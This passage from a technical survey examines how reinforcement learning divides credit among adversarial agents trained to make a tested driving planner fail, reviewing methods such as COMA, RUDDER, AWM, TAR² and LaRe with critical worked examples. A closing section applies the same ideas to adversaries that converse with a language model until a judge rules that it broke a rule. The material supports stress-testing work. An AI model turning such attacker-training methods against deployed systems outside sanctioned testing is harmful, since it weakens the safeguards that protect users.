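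At step 95 of case 1, B is already level with the tested car. If A chooses each of its five manoeuvres with probability 0.2 and only braking causes the crash, an accurate critic predicts 1 for braking and 0 for the rest. The baseline is then 0.2, so braking has an advantage of 0.8 and any other manoeuvre has an advantage of −0.2. If only one of B's five equally likely manoeuvres keeps the lane blocked, that manoeuvre also has an advantage of 0.8. The critic predicts 1 whatever C does, so C's advantage is 1 − 1 = 0.

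In case 2, B's move and A's braking each guarantee the crash whatever the other adversary does, so both advantages are 0, as with leave-one-out credit.

Unlike leave-one-out credit, COMA's advantages change as the adversaries learn. Once A brakes 95 per cent of the time in case 1, the advantage of braking is only 0.05. A small advantage can therefore mean that the action was unimportant or that the adversary has already learned it, so a tester can't tell from the advantages alone what caused a particular crash.

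Foerster and colleagues proved that the baseline leaves the average update unchanged. The baseline $b$ does not depend on agent $i$'s action, so its contribution to the policy gradient is

$$\sum_{u_i} \pi_i(u_i)\,\nabla \log \pi_i(u_i)\, b = b\,\nabla \sum_{u_i} \pi_i(u_i) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

COMA moves each adversary's policy, on average, in the same direction as the shared reward would with the same critic. Its benefit is lower noise, which matters most when failures are few.

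Three adversaries with five manoeuvres each have 125 joint actions, so a critic with one output per joint action would need 125 outputs. COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs one value for each of agent $i$'s own actions. It therefore needs only five outputs, and one pass through the network gives every term in the baseline.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in StarCraft. Testers can't reset the game to an arbitrary state, so they can't replay a moment exactly. Each agent controlled one unit and saw only its surroundings. The table gives the average percentage of battles won.

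| Team | Separate critics (better of two versions) | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27 | 39 | 47 |

The middle column is the fairest comparison because that version has the same kind of critic as COMA but subtracts something different. COMA beat it by 4 to 10 points in all four battles, though the confidence intervals overlap in all but the one with wraiths.

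This is weaker evidence for a pass-or-fail test. The StarCraft agents received a reward at every step for damage done, minus half the damage taken, plus 10 points for each kill and at least 200 for a win, so a critic had plenty to learn from. In a driving test with ten failures in 10,000 runs, the critic might see very few examples of A braking at all, and would have to use them to predict what happens if A doesn't brake. If the prediction is wrong, the credit is wrong too, whereas a rerun in an exact simulator would give the right answer. The later StarCraft studies mentioned earlier also found that agents trained on the team reward alone could match those trained with elaborate credit methods.

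### Rewarding help given to the others

Ayvaz and colleagues use the comparison in a shaping reward for adversarial drivers. Let $W_{-i}(s)$ be the discounted reward that the other adversaries would collect from then on if adversary $i$ were removed in state $s$. The paper defines the potential as $\Phi(s) = -W_{-i}(s)$ and the extra reward as $\Phi(s) - \gamma\Phi(s')$.

Both signs are the reverse of what one would expect from the shaping theorem, whose extra reward is $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. Substituting the definition of the potential shows that the two reversals cancel:

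$$F_i(s,s') = \gamma\, W_{-i}(s') - W_{-i}(s)$$

This is the standard form with $W_{-i}$ as the potential. Adversary $i$ earns a bonus when a step leaves the other adversaries better able to cause a crash without $i$.

Suppose B swerves towards the tested car, which moves into A's lane to avoid B. If the others' expected reward without B rises from 0.2 to 0.5, B earns a bonus of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25, where 0.9 is the paper's discount factor. B gets it immediately, long before any crash.

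In case 1, by contrast, B helps by occupying the neighbouring lane, which is free again as soon as B vanishes. At step 40 the others have no better chance without B than before, so B gets no bonus for drawing level. It gets one only after A has braked and the tested car no longer has time to change lanes. The potential credits effects that outlast the adversary's presence, but not help that depends on the adversary staying where it is.

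The bonus is added to the shared reward, so C still receives 1 for a crash it had nothing to do with. C's bonus also rises when A brakes, because $W_{-C}$ measures the prospects of A and B. But C's own action doesn't affect these prospects, so on average the bonus doesn't favour one of C's actions over another.

Computing $W_{-i}$ exactly would require removing adversary $i$ at every step of every run and simulating the rest of the run without it. Ayvaz and colleagues instead train a second network to estimate it. At each real step, their algorithm removes an adversary, simulates one more step without it and uses the result to train this network. They repeat the removal several times to improve the estimate. The simulator must therefore be able to branch from the middle of a run, but only for one step at a time.

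The published pseudocode also uses the network's estimate as the potential in final states, where the shaping theorem requires a potential of 0. The shaped reward may therefore favour a different policy from the original reward. This problem is separate from the one caused by several adversaries learning at once.

The paper's abstract claims that the new reward outperforms both individual and shared rewards, but the results are more modest. The researchers ran each set of trained adversaries from 10,000 random starting states on a simple driving simulator and scored it by the number of collisions with the tested car minus twice the number of collisions between adversaries. Many of the adversaries trained with the new reward scored around 5,800, and the rest did about as well as those trained with individual rewards. The paper calls this a "mild win" and describes the evaluation as very preliminary,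 because performance still varied between trained agents. The win was also for the best of four weights for the bonus. The advantage over the shared reward was clearer.

### Turning attackers back into ordinary traffic

Removing a car from the road changes the traffic as well as the attack. *Adversarial World Modeling* (AWM), which Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) presented in *World Models as Adversaries*, instead keeps the car on the road and makes it drive normally. It starts from a network trained to predict how road users move. The network builds each car's path from a vocabulary of 1,024 short movements, much as a language model builds a sentence from words.

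The researchers give each car a label that makes it either an attacker or background traffic. The background label starts as a vector of zeros, so a scene without attackers looks the same as it did before the adversarial training. The same network drives a car in either role, so changing the car's label is enough to produce the second run.

Let $U(S)$ be the utility of the tested planner, the part of the driving system that chooses its path, when the cars in $S$ attack and all others drive normally. For an attacker $i$ in the set $S$, the method computes

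$$\Delta_i^{\text{loo}} = U(S \setminus \{i\}) - U(S), \qquad \Delta^{\text{team}} = U(\varnothing) - U(S)$$

and its reward is $\omega_{\text{loo}}\Delta_i^{\text{loo}} + \omega_{\text{team}}\Delta^{\text{team}}$, where the two weights are fixed. The first term is leave-one-out credit and the second is what the whole group achieved. The terms are positive when an attack hurts the planner.

If the utility were 0 for a crash and 1 otherwise, and both weights were one half, A and B would each get 1 in case 1 and ½ in case 2. The team term thus gives A and B credit in case 2, where leave-one-out credit gives them zero. But it also rewards adversaries that do nothing, so C would get ½ if the method paired it with A in case 2.

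For two attackers, Nie and colleagues show that the same quantities also give the Shapley value:

$$\phi_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Delta^{\text{team}} + \Delta_i^{\text{loo}} - \Delta_j^{\text{loo}}\big)$$

This is ½(1 + 1 − 1) = ½ in case 1 and ½(1 + 0 − 0) = ½ in case 2, as in the table above. The method doesn't use the Shapley value as its reward, which is probably better given the conflict described earlier.

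As with COMA, the average update provably points in the same direction as one computed from the team's reward. The proof requires that the comparison run not depend on what the attacker did in the original run. Replaying the other cars' recorded movements could break this condition, since those cars may have been reacting to the attacker. The method therefore simulates the comparison afresh, which adds some random variation. A tester who wants to explain a particular crash would prefer to replay the recorded movements, because a fresh simulation also changes what the other cars do.

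The planner's utility here is much more informative than one bit. It sums scores over an eight-second run, with a weight of 5 for time-to-collision, 2 each for comfort and keeping to the speed limit, and 1 for progress. Collisions and leaving the road count against the planner. Attackers can therefore learn from runs in which they only slow the planner or make it brake sharply.

### When a second attacker is worth adding

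AWM allows at most two attackers and chooses them in sequence, which avoids testing every pair.

1. It simulates the scene with ordinary traffic and scores each car as a potential threat, based on closeness, time-to-collision, blocking and cutting in. Implausible movements lower the score.
2. It keeps up to five candidates, favouring cars that threaten the planner at different moments.
3. A learned selector picks the first attacker. Its training target for each car is $U(\varnothing) - U(\{i\})$, the damage the car does alone.
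4. A second network ranks the possible partners by how much more damage each would do alongside the first attacker.
5. A final network estimates the probability that the best partner would help at all, and the method adds the partner only if this exceeds a threshold.

With a pass-or-fail signal, this sequence would have trouble with case 1, because no car causes a crash alone. The selector's target is therefore 0 for A, B and C, which gives no basis for choosing A or B over C. The summed utility can break the tie, because A's braking makes the planner brake too, even when the neighbouring lane is free.

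Nie and colleagues also work out the best threshold for the last step. If a useful partner lowers the planner's utility by $m_+$ on average, and a harmful one raises it by $m_-$, the attackers gain from adding the partner when its probability of helping exceeds

$$\frac{m_-}{m_+ + m_-}$$

For instance, if a useful partner does 0.03 of extra damage and a harmful one undoes 0.01, a probability above 25 per cent that the partner is useful is enough.

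### Does the division of credit make a difference?

The ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, include a direct comparison with a shared reward. All of them tested Plan-R1, the planner that the attackers trained against. The first results column is the gap between a fixed reference reward in ordinary traffic and the planner's average reward in the worst fifth of scenes. The second is the planner's score out of 100 on difficult scenes from nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded traffic. The last is the average distance between the simulated and recorded paths, a rough measure of realism.

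| Version | Drop in worst fifth | Planner's score | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 0.058 | 75.86 | 1.04 |
| Full method | 0.208 | 71.71 | 1.55 |
| Same reward for all candidates | 0.087 | 75.10 | 11.80 |
| Learned choice of attacker, no role-switched credit | 0.123 | 74.20 | 19.50 |
| Fixed threat scores, no learned credit | 0.134 | 73.20 | 1.77 |
| Always one attacker | 0.112 | 74.40 | 1.38 |
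| Always two attackers | 0.228 | 69.60 | 2.35 |
| No check on whether the partner helps | 0.216 | 71.40 | 2.10 |
| Attack movements inserted into ordinary traffic | 0.093 | 75.50 | 1.42 |

When every candidate received the same reward, the attackers lowered the planner's score by less than 1 point, compared with about 4 for the full method. They also strayed much further from realistic paths. This supports individual credit more directly than Wachi's experiments do, because the gap is large and the scene has several possible attackers.

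The two versions also differed in which cars received a reward, because the shared reward went to all the candidates rather than only to the active attackers. No version removes just the leave-one-out term or just the team term, so we can't tell which term matters. The tables have no error bars, and a version without the learned ranking of partners appears in two of them with slightly different drops, 0.142 and 0.150, so small differences between rows may mean little.

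The check on the second attacker mainly improves realism. Always using two attackers hurt the planner more but moved the traffic further from the recorded paths. In the offline comparison, the full method used two attackers in 34 per cent of scenes, matching the share where a second attacker did extra damage.

The attackers were less selective in the full simulation, where the method reassigns roles during the run. On average, about 1.9 of a possible two attackers were active. However, about half of the proposed movements failed plausibility checks, so the simulator replaced them with ordinary driving.

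### Lower scores, but few extra collisions

Nie and colleagues then ran the trained attackers against seven planners. Every planner scored lower under attack than in ordinary traffic, and the average score fell from 70.24 to 67.46. The researchers had trained the attackers against one of these planners, Plan-R1, and had retrained another to resist the attacks. The other five lost 2.4 points on average, so the attacks transfer to planners that played no part in the training.

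Averaging the separate parts of the score shows where the damage occurred.

| Part of the score | Ordinary traffic | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 80.9 | 76.3 |
| Time-to-collision | 76.2 | 72.7 |
| Collisions | 87.7 | 87.4 |

A higher collision score means fewer collisions, so the attackers barely increased the number of collisions. Two planners had slightly better collision scores under attack. The attackers mostly slowed the planners down and forced them into tighter gaps, which fits a utility that penalises slow progress and short times to collision. Such attacks are useful for finding weaknesses in ordinary driving, but they don't show that this way of assigning credit would help adversaries rewarded only for crashes.

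Retraining Plan-R1 against the attackers raised its score on the difficult nuPlan scenes from 77.45 to 80.05 when traffic did not react to the planner, and by 1.28 points when it did. On InterPlan, a benchmark with added hazards such as jaywalkers and accident sites, the score rose from 56.64 to 58.74. The largest gain was 5.81 points, on a set of 80 pedestrian scenes that the researchers built themselves.

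The retrained planner also had fewer collisions than the original when the learned model drove the surrounding traffic normally. Its collision score rose from 89.15 to 93.38, but its progress score fell from 87.93 to 83.60, so some of the safety improvement may have come from driving more cautiously.

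## How can credit be spread over the moments of an episode?

Leave-one-out credit and Shapley values can show that B contributed to a crash, but not that it did so by drawing level with the tested car at step 40. Wachi's method spreads rewards over the steps, but by a fixed rule based on distance. *Return decomposition* learns from recorded runs how to spread them. A model assigns a reward to each step, and training adjusts the model until the rewards in each run add up to that run's outcome. The adversaries then learn from these rewards instead of the single reward at the end.

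### When moving a reward is safe

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) shows when this replacement leaves the best policy unchanged. It calls two decision problems *return-equivalent* if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. Policies are ranked by expected return, so the same ones are best in both problems. The simplest way to guarantee return-equivalence is to make the new rewards in every run add up to the old total, which here is 1 for a failing run and 0 for a safe one.

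The per-step rewards have to add up exactly to the episode's total reward, but no model fits perfectly, so RUDDER adds the remainder as a correction after the last step. If the per-step rewards in a failing run add up to 0.7 instead of 1, the correction is 0.3.

The result also assumes that episodes end and that later rewards count as much as earlier ones. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving a reward of 1 from step 100 to step 40 raises its value at the first step from about 0.37 to 0.68. Discounting would therefore train an adversary to cause failures whose credit arrives early, even if they are less likely.

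Potential-based shaping, described earlier, also preserves the best policy, but it leaves the original reward at the end of the run, so the learner still has to trace that reward back to the actions that earned it. Redistribution moves the reward itself. Preserving the best policy does not ensure that a learner will find it, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that their method could settle on a worse one.

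### Rewarding a change in the forecast

Many redistributions satisfy the condition, including the original terminal reward. The ideal one, according to Arjona-Medina and colleagues, leaves no expected reward for later, so that the immediate reward already contains everything an action is expected to achieve. They proved that the new reward $\tilde r_t$ must then have the average value

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r_t \mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1},s_t,a_t] = q(s_t,a_t) - q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

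where $q$ is the expected return under the original reward. With a pass-or-fail signal, each step therefore earns the change in the probability of failure.

Suppose that in case 1, where B blocks a lane and A brakes, the adversaries' current policies cause a failure in 1 per cent of runs. The chance of failure rises to 20 per cent once B draws level. At step 95, A either brakes, which makes the crash certain, or misses its opportunity to cause one.

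| Moment | Reward if A brakes | Reward if A does not brake |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B draws level at step 40 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| A's choice at step 95 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.00 |

B's manoeuvre earns 0.19 in both runs, at the moment B makes it. Under the terminal signal, it would earn 1 in one run and 0 in the other, 60 steps later. But the new rewards divide credit only over time, so if all three adversaries share them, C also receives 0.19 at step 40.

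In practice $q$ is unknown, so RUDDER estimates it with an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps. The network predicts the final outcome at every step, and each reward is the difference between two successive predictions. A network without memory makes each prediction separately, so its errors vary from step to step and create rewards for actions that changed nothing. The LSTM's successive predictions share the same memory, so their errors tend to cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

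Late states can also make earlier actions look irrelevant. The last frame of a crash shows two cars touching, so a network could predict the outcome from that frame alone. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away" and address it by giving the network the changes between successive steps instead of the full states, assuming that these changes are independent of one another. That assumption is doubtful in driving, where the change from a small gap to contact still reveals the crash. Requiring a prediction at every step probably helps more, because the network can then reduce its error at step 50 only by using what happened before step 50.

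Like a critic, RUDDER's network predicts 0 throughout an episode until it has been trained on a failure, so the correction at the end of the first failing run is the original reward of 1. To learn more from rare outcomes, RUDDER stores episodes that the network predicted badly and trains on them more often, much as Wachi's buffer replays failures.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on three small artificial tasks. In one, an agent makes 20 moves on a grid, but only the first two matter. The right pair loses 50 points immediately and earns 150 at the end, while any other pair earns 50 immediately. RUDDER learned this task faster than potential-based shaping, even when the potentials came from RUDDER's own redistribution of reward. Its advantage over the other methods grew roughly exponentially with the delay in reward.

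The results on 52 Atari games were more modest. Adding RUDDER to PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, sped up learning on 32 games and slowed it on 20. It raised final scores on 29 and lowered them on 23, a split that chance could easily produce. The gains were larger on four games chosen for their delayed rewards.

### Fitting rewards that add up

A more direct approach is to treat the per-step rewards as unknowns in a set of equations. Each run supplies one equation, in which the rewards of all its steps add up to its outcome. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, estimated the rewards by least squares. With a neural network $\hat r_\theta$ in place of a table, the training loss is

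$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{runs}}\left[\Big(R - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2\right]$$

where $R$ is the outcome of the run.

There are far fewer equations than unknowns. In the example of 10,000 runs with 100 steps each, 10,000 outcomes have to determine rewards for a million steps, so many solutions fit equally well, and some are useless for learning. For a collision test, one perfect solution gives 1 to the step at which the cars touch and 0 to every other step. This is the same as the terminal signal, so a network could reach zero loss without giving the adversaries any new information.

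Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, avoided fitting a model altogether. They give every step the average outcome of the recorded runs that contain it:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid (s,a) \text{ occurs in the run}\big]$$

This *uniform redistribution* gives every step in a run the same credit, but averaging over many runs can still distinguish the steps. Suppose ten of 10,000 runs fail, B draws level in 50 runs including those ten, and C stays far behind in 9,000 runs, also including the ten. The average credit is 10/50 = 0.2 for B's manoeuvre and about 0.001 for C's.

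However, every step that B then spends alongside the tested car also earns about 0.2, because those steps occur in the same 50 runs. The averages identify situations associated with failure, but not the move that created them. An adversary could also earn the reward by staying in such a situation without causing a crash. The method corrects for this gradually, since each new safe run enters the average and lowers the reward.

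Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, found a way to interpolate between the two approaches. Their model has to predict the outcome from $K$ randomly chosen steps instead of all $T$:

$$L_K(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(R - \frac{T}{K}\sum_{t\in I} \hat r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2\right]$$

Here $I$ is the random selection, and the factor $T/K$ scales its sum up to the full length of the run. Ren and colleagues proved that

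$$L_K = L + \mathbb{E}\left[T^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat r_\theta)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\Big(1-\frac{K-1}{T-1}\Big)\right]$$

where the variance is over the steps of a run. With $K = T$ the second term vanishes and leaves ordinary least squares. With $K = 1$ the best solution is uniform redistribution, divided by the length of the run. Values in between penalise rewards that vary sharply within a run.

This penalty rules out the useless solution for collisions. In a failing run of 100 steps, putting the whole reward on the last step gives a loss of 0 under ordinary least squares. With $K = 10$ the loss is 9, because the 10 sampled steps usually omit the last step, which gives a prediction of 0, and occasionally include it, which gives a prediction of 10. A model that always predicts 0 has a loss of only 1. The penalty therefore pushes credit towards earlier steps, but it would also push credit away from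 a single decisive action.

Ren and colleagues tested the method on MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which artificial bodies learn to walk and run. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, and the model processed 64 steps at a time. Across 30 training runs per task, randomised decomposition generally learned faster and reached better policies than uniform redistribution or RUDDER. A version without the variance penalty did worse on most tasks. Ren and colleagues suggest that RUDDER struggled because predicting a distant outcome is hard and requires fresh data from the current policy.

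### What a sum cannot express

Suppose that a failure needs two moves, one by A and one by B, and that each adversary independently makes its move in half of all runs. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be 1 if the adversary makes its move and 0 if it doesn't. A model that gives each move a fixed reward can only predict

$$\hat R = c + w_A x_A + w_B x_B$$

The least-squares fit is $c = -\tfrac14$ and $w_A = w_B = \tfrac12$.

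| Moves made | True outcome | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −¼ |
| A's only | 0 | ¼ |
| B's only | 0 | ¼ |
| Both | 1 | ¾ |

A run with only one of the moves earns ¼, although one move alone never causes a failure.

This partial credit can help learning. The weight of ½ on B's move equals the amount by which the move raises the chance of failure, given A's current behaviour. B receives this credit in every run where it makes the move, even when A does not follow up. The credit is therefore a steadier signal than the raw outcome, and it correctly encourages B to make the move.

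However, the help is weakest when the adversaries need it most, because the weight on each move equals the frequency of the other. If A brakes in only 1 per cent of runs, the weight on B's move is 0.01.

Partial credit can also favour the wrong plan. Suppose the adversaries can either make one move reliably or attempt both moves, which succeeds in 40 per cent of runs and otherwise achieves neither. The first plan never causes a failure but earns ¼ per run. The second earns 0.4 × ¾ − 0.6 × ¼ = 0.15, so the adversaries learn the harmless plan. Refitting the model on the new runs would eventually lower the reward for one move. A correction at the end of each run, as in RUDDER, would fix the ranking immediately, because the plans would again earn 0 and 0.4 per run.

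The weights don't reliably explain what caused a failure. If either move were enough alone, as in case 2, the fit would still give each move a weight of ½, and only the constant would change, from −¼ to ¼. Like Shapley values, the weights can't show whether the failure needed both moves.

The problem disappears if the state records the earlier move. When A brakes in case 1, the state shows B alongside the tested car. A model given the full state can assign 1 to braking while the lane is blocked and 0 to braking while it is free, and the rewards then add up correctly. The problem remains when the model scores each adversary from only part of the state, or when the state has no trace of the earlier move.

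### Dividing over time and adversaries together

The methods so far produce one reward per step. With several adversaries, someone still has to decide who receives it.

Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2022), in *Agent-Temporal Attention for Reward Redistribution in Episodic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a model called AREL that takes account of both time and agents. It uses attention, the mechanism in language models that weights some parts of the input more than others. For agent $i$ at step $t$, the first stage computes

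$$x_{i,t} = \sum_{t'\le t} \alpha_{t,t'}\, v_{i,t'}, \qquad \alpha_{t,t'} \propto \exp\!\big(q_{i,t}\cdot k_{i,t'}/\sqrt{D}\big)$$

where $q$, $k$ and $v$ are learned summaries of the agent's observations, each a vector of length $D$. The weights $\alpha$ add up to 1 and determine how much each earlier moment matters. A second stage does the same across agents at a single step. In case 1, the first stage could connect B's position at step 95 with its arrival at step 40, and the second could connect B's position with A's braking.

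AREL then adds up the agents' results into a single team reward for each step. It therefore uses the relations between agents to estimate when something important happened, but C still earns as much as A and B. Xiao and colleagues compared it with three other redistribution methods on three tasks in Particle World, a simple two-dimensional environment, and three StarCraft battles. AREL earned higher rewards in Particle World and won more often in StarCraft.

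Kapoor and colleagues went further in 2025 with TAR², which pays each agent separately. It divides the outcome $R$ in two stages:

$$r_{i,t} = w^{\text{agent}}_{i,t}\; w^{\text{time}}_t\; R$$

The time weights add up to 1 over the run, and the agent weights add up to 1 at each step, so the rewards add up to $R$. If the model gave step 40 a weight of 0.2 and credited it all to B, and gave step 95 a weight of 0.8 and credited it all to A, then A would receive $0.8R$, B would receive $0.2R$ and C would receive nothing.

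The weights come from a network like AREL's, with three additions. The network takes information about how the run ended as input, learns to predict each agent's actions as a side task, and scales its outputs so they add up to the true outcome. Removing any of these made learning slower or less stable.

Kapoor and colleagues compared TAR² with uniform redistribution, two versions of AREL and another method that divides rewards over time and agents. They used three scenarios from a football simulator and three from SMACLite, a simplified version of the StarCraft battles. TAR² earned the highest rewards in all six. In football, it matched or beat agents that received the simulator's detailed rewards at every step. TAR² gives each agent its own reward, so algorithms designed for a single learner can train the agents. *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse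 Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the work, reports that such algorithms did at least as well as multi-agent ones.

In a pass-or-fail test, multiplying by $R$ makes every reward in a safe run 0, so at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 the method adds no information in 999 runs out of 1,000. B gets no reward for drawing level if A then misses its chance, and C can't lose reward for spoiling a trap. RUDDER, by contrast, can give both positive and negative rewards within the same safe run.

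Kapoor and colleagues also claim to prove that TAR² preserves the best policy, because its rewards are a form of potential-based shaping. Their potential for agent $i$ is the share of $R$ the agent has received so far. The shaping theorem requires a potential that depends only on the state, but this one also depends on how the run will end. The same position at step 40 could have a potential of 0.2 in a run that later fails and 0 in one that doesn't. The extra rewards also don't cancel out over a run, since they add up to the agent's whole share.

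The proof assumes that A keeps the shared reward and receives its own share on top, which can lead A to prefer the less reliable attack. In the earlier example, A's solo attack works 80 per cent of the time and the trap with B always works. If the shares match the contributions, A earns an average of 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 for attacking alone and 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for the trap, so it prefers the solo attack, as it does with Shapley values. A related proof, that each agent's updates keep their original direction, treats the agent's share as a constant, but the share varies from run to run.

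### Letting a language model choose the features

A network that has to fit one number per run can easily rely on irrelevant details of the state. Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Reward*, reduced this risk with LaRe, a method that uses a language model to choose the network's inputs.

1. The researchers describe the task and the meaning of each state variable to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.
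2. The model writes several versions of a function $\phi(s,a)$ that turns the state and action into a few meaningful features, then combines them into an improved version.
3. A program runs the function on sample states and returns any errors to the model until the code works.
4. A small network $f$ learns to turn the features into rewards, with the same least-squares loss as before and $f(\phi(s,a))$ as the reward at each step.

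The language model thus proposes features that might matter, and the recorded outcomes determine how much each one does. In a driving test, it might suggest time-to-collision and whether the neighbouring lane is free. The second feature would reveal B's contribution in case 1, which distance and time-to-collision both miss. But the list is based on familiar kinds of failure, so it could leave out the feature needed to explain an unfamiliar one.

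To check the features, Qu and colleagues measured how strongly they correlated with the benchmarks' true per-step rewards, which the learner never saw.

| Task | Raw variables | Average correlation | Generated features | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation, 6 agents | 26 | 0.02 | 5.6 | 0.50 |
| Predator and prey, 6 agents | 28 | 0.01 | 5.4 | 0.12 |
| Running (HalfCheetah) | 17 | 0.22 | 4.8 | 0.53 |
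| Standing up (HumanoidStandup) | 376 | 0.20 | 5.6 | 0.49 |

The feature counts are averages over several generated functions. Without the check in step 3, at most 40 per cent of the functions ran, though newer language models would probably do better.

LaRe outperformed the other decomposition methods on four MuJoCo tasks and on particle tasks with 6, 15 and 30 agents, with five random seeds each. On some tasks it also outperformed training on the true per-step rewards. Averaging the rewards across agents at each step reduced performance considerably, which supports giving agents individual credit.

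### From games to failure tests

The RUDDER experiments covered artificial tasks and Atari games, and the randomised decomposition experiments covered simulated bodies learning to move. AREL and TAR² were for cooperative teams. None of the experiments on these methods trained adversaries to make a fixed system fail.

The experiment closest to adversarial testing is a competitive version of LaRe's predator-and-prey task. Qu and colleagues trained both sides together, once with LaRe and once with ordinary least squares, and then played the resulting policies against each other. LaRe produced better predators and better prey. Predators that surround their prey resemble adversaries that box in a car, but this prey was also learning, whereas a tested system stays fixed. The generated features also had the weakest correlation with the true reward in this kind of task.

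The feedback in most of these tests was also more informative than a failure signal. For MuJoCo, football, SMACLite and LaRe's particle tasks, the researchers withheld a benchmark's per-step rewards and gave their sum at the end. The total varied from run to run, and a correct set of per-step rewards existed for the model to recover. A collision test provides one bit, usually 0, and its only natural per-step reward is that same bit at the final step. Good results on the benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that the same methods would find B's move at step 40.

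If a simulator can restart from the middle of a run, testers can check a learned reward directly. For B's manoeuvre, they would restart many times from just before step 40 and from just after it, and compare the failure rates. About 100 runs from each point would be enough to distinguish a 1 per cent failure rate from a 20 per cent one.

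## How is a verdict on a whole conversation divided among its turns?

An adversary testing a language model may exchange ten messages with it before a judge decides, once, whether the model broke a rule. An agent, which is a language model that operates software, might look up some records, change one and stop before a program checks the result. In both cases, one verdict covers every *turn*, meaning a message or tool call together with the response to it.

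Most research on this problem trains agents to complete tasks, so a reward of 1 means that the agent succeeded. For an adversary, the same reward would mean that the tested system failed, but the credit has to be divided in the same way.

### Terminal, delayed and per-turn rewards

*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of reward. In one experiment, an agent calls a search engine in its first turn and answers a trivia question in its second. It can earn up to 0.7 for the search and up to 1.2 for the answer, including 0.2 for the right format. Suppose the search earns the full 0.7, but the agent then gives a wrong answer in the right format.

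| Kind of reward | After the search | After the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal: the final answer only | 0 | 0.2 |
| Delayed: everything, paid at the end | 0 | 0.9 |
| Per-turn: each part when the agent earns it | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The delayed and per-turn rewards have the same total, so without discounting they are return-equivalent in RUDDER's sense. A pass-or-fail test supplies only the delayed reward, at the end of the conversation.

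GRPO, the group-based training method described earlier, calculates one advantage for each attempt and gives it to every token (a word or part of a word) in that attempt, so it doesn't distinguish between turns. If one attempt in eight succeeds, all of its tokens get a positive advantage, including those in turns that contributed nothing. Every token in the other seven gets a negative advantage, even if an attempt went wrong only in its last turn. Averaged over many attempts, these advantages can still separate useful turns from useless ones, as uniform redistribution does.

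Wei and colleagues attribute unstable training on long tasks to this coarse credit, and many newer methods are designed to give more credit to the turns that mattered. Researchers who train one language model to expose another's failures in conversation have also split credit both between turns and between the tokens within a turn.

### Four ways to reward the same conversations

*Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rewarding particular turns helps. The agent, the open model Qwen3-14B, handled customer requests for a simulated shop in the benchmark τ²-bench. After each conversation, a program compared the shop's database with what it should have contained.

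For each of five random seeds, the researchers collected one batch of conversations, with six attempts at each of eight tasks. They trained separate copies of the agent on that batch, so the copies differed only in their rewards. The scores below are the average share of the required database changes that each copy made correctly on 19 other tasks.

| Version | How it assigns credit | Score |
|---|---|---|
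| Untrained | none | 0.522 |
| Binary | 1 if the task succeeded, 0 if not | 0.484 |
| Uniform | graded score for the final database, with the same advantage at every turn | 0.563 |
| Progress-targeted | same graded score, divided according to how much each turn improved the database | 0.510 |
| Randomly targeted | same division, with the shares moved to random turns | 0.513 |

Progress-targeted credit did worse than uniform credit on all five seeds, although it used more information. A control that targeted turns at random did about as well as progress-targeted credit. It should have done worse if progress-targeted credit had failed because it picked the wrong turns. Zhou and colleagues conclude that concentrating credit on a few turns hurts performance, whichever turns are chosen.

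The control is less decisive here than the averages suggest, because the randomly targeted version ran on only four seeds. On those seeds the progress-targeted version averaged 0.499, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the two runs from −0.07 to +0.10. Choosing the right turns could therefore still raise the score by more than the gap between targeted and uniform credit. A second benchmark, BFCL V3, gives better evidence. Over eight seeds, targeted credit scored 0.036 below uniform credit and random credit scored 0.034 below it, and the interval for the difference between targeted and random credit stayed within 0.031 of zero.

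The binary and uniform versions both spread their credit evenly, but the uniform version starts from a graded score, so its advantage of 0.079 shows the benefit of a more informative verdict. About 90 per cent of its groups contained attempts with different rewards, compared with 65 per cent under the binary reward. A version with only three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) scored 0.560, almost as much as the full grading. For adversarial testing, this suggests that a judge who can report "nearly failed" as well as "failed" and "passed" might help more than a clever way of dividing a pass-or-fail verdict.

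Training on the binary reward also left the agent worse than before on four of the five seeds. This result is tentative because the scores are noisy. When the researchers re-evaluated four of the uniformly trained copies on the same tasks, their scores changed by −0.04 to +0.16. The researchers therefore compared versions only within the same round of evaluation, where much of this noise affects both versions in the same way.

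### How much of the chain the checker can see

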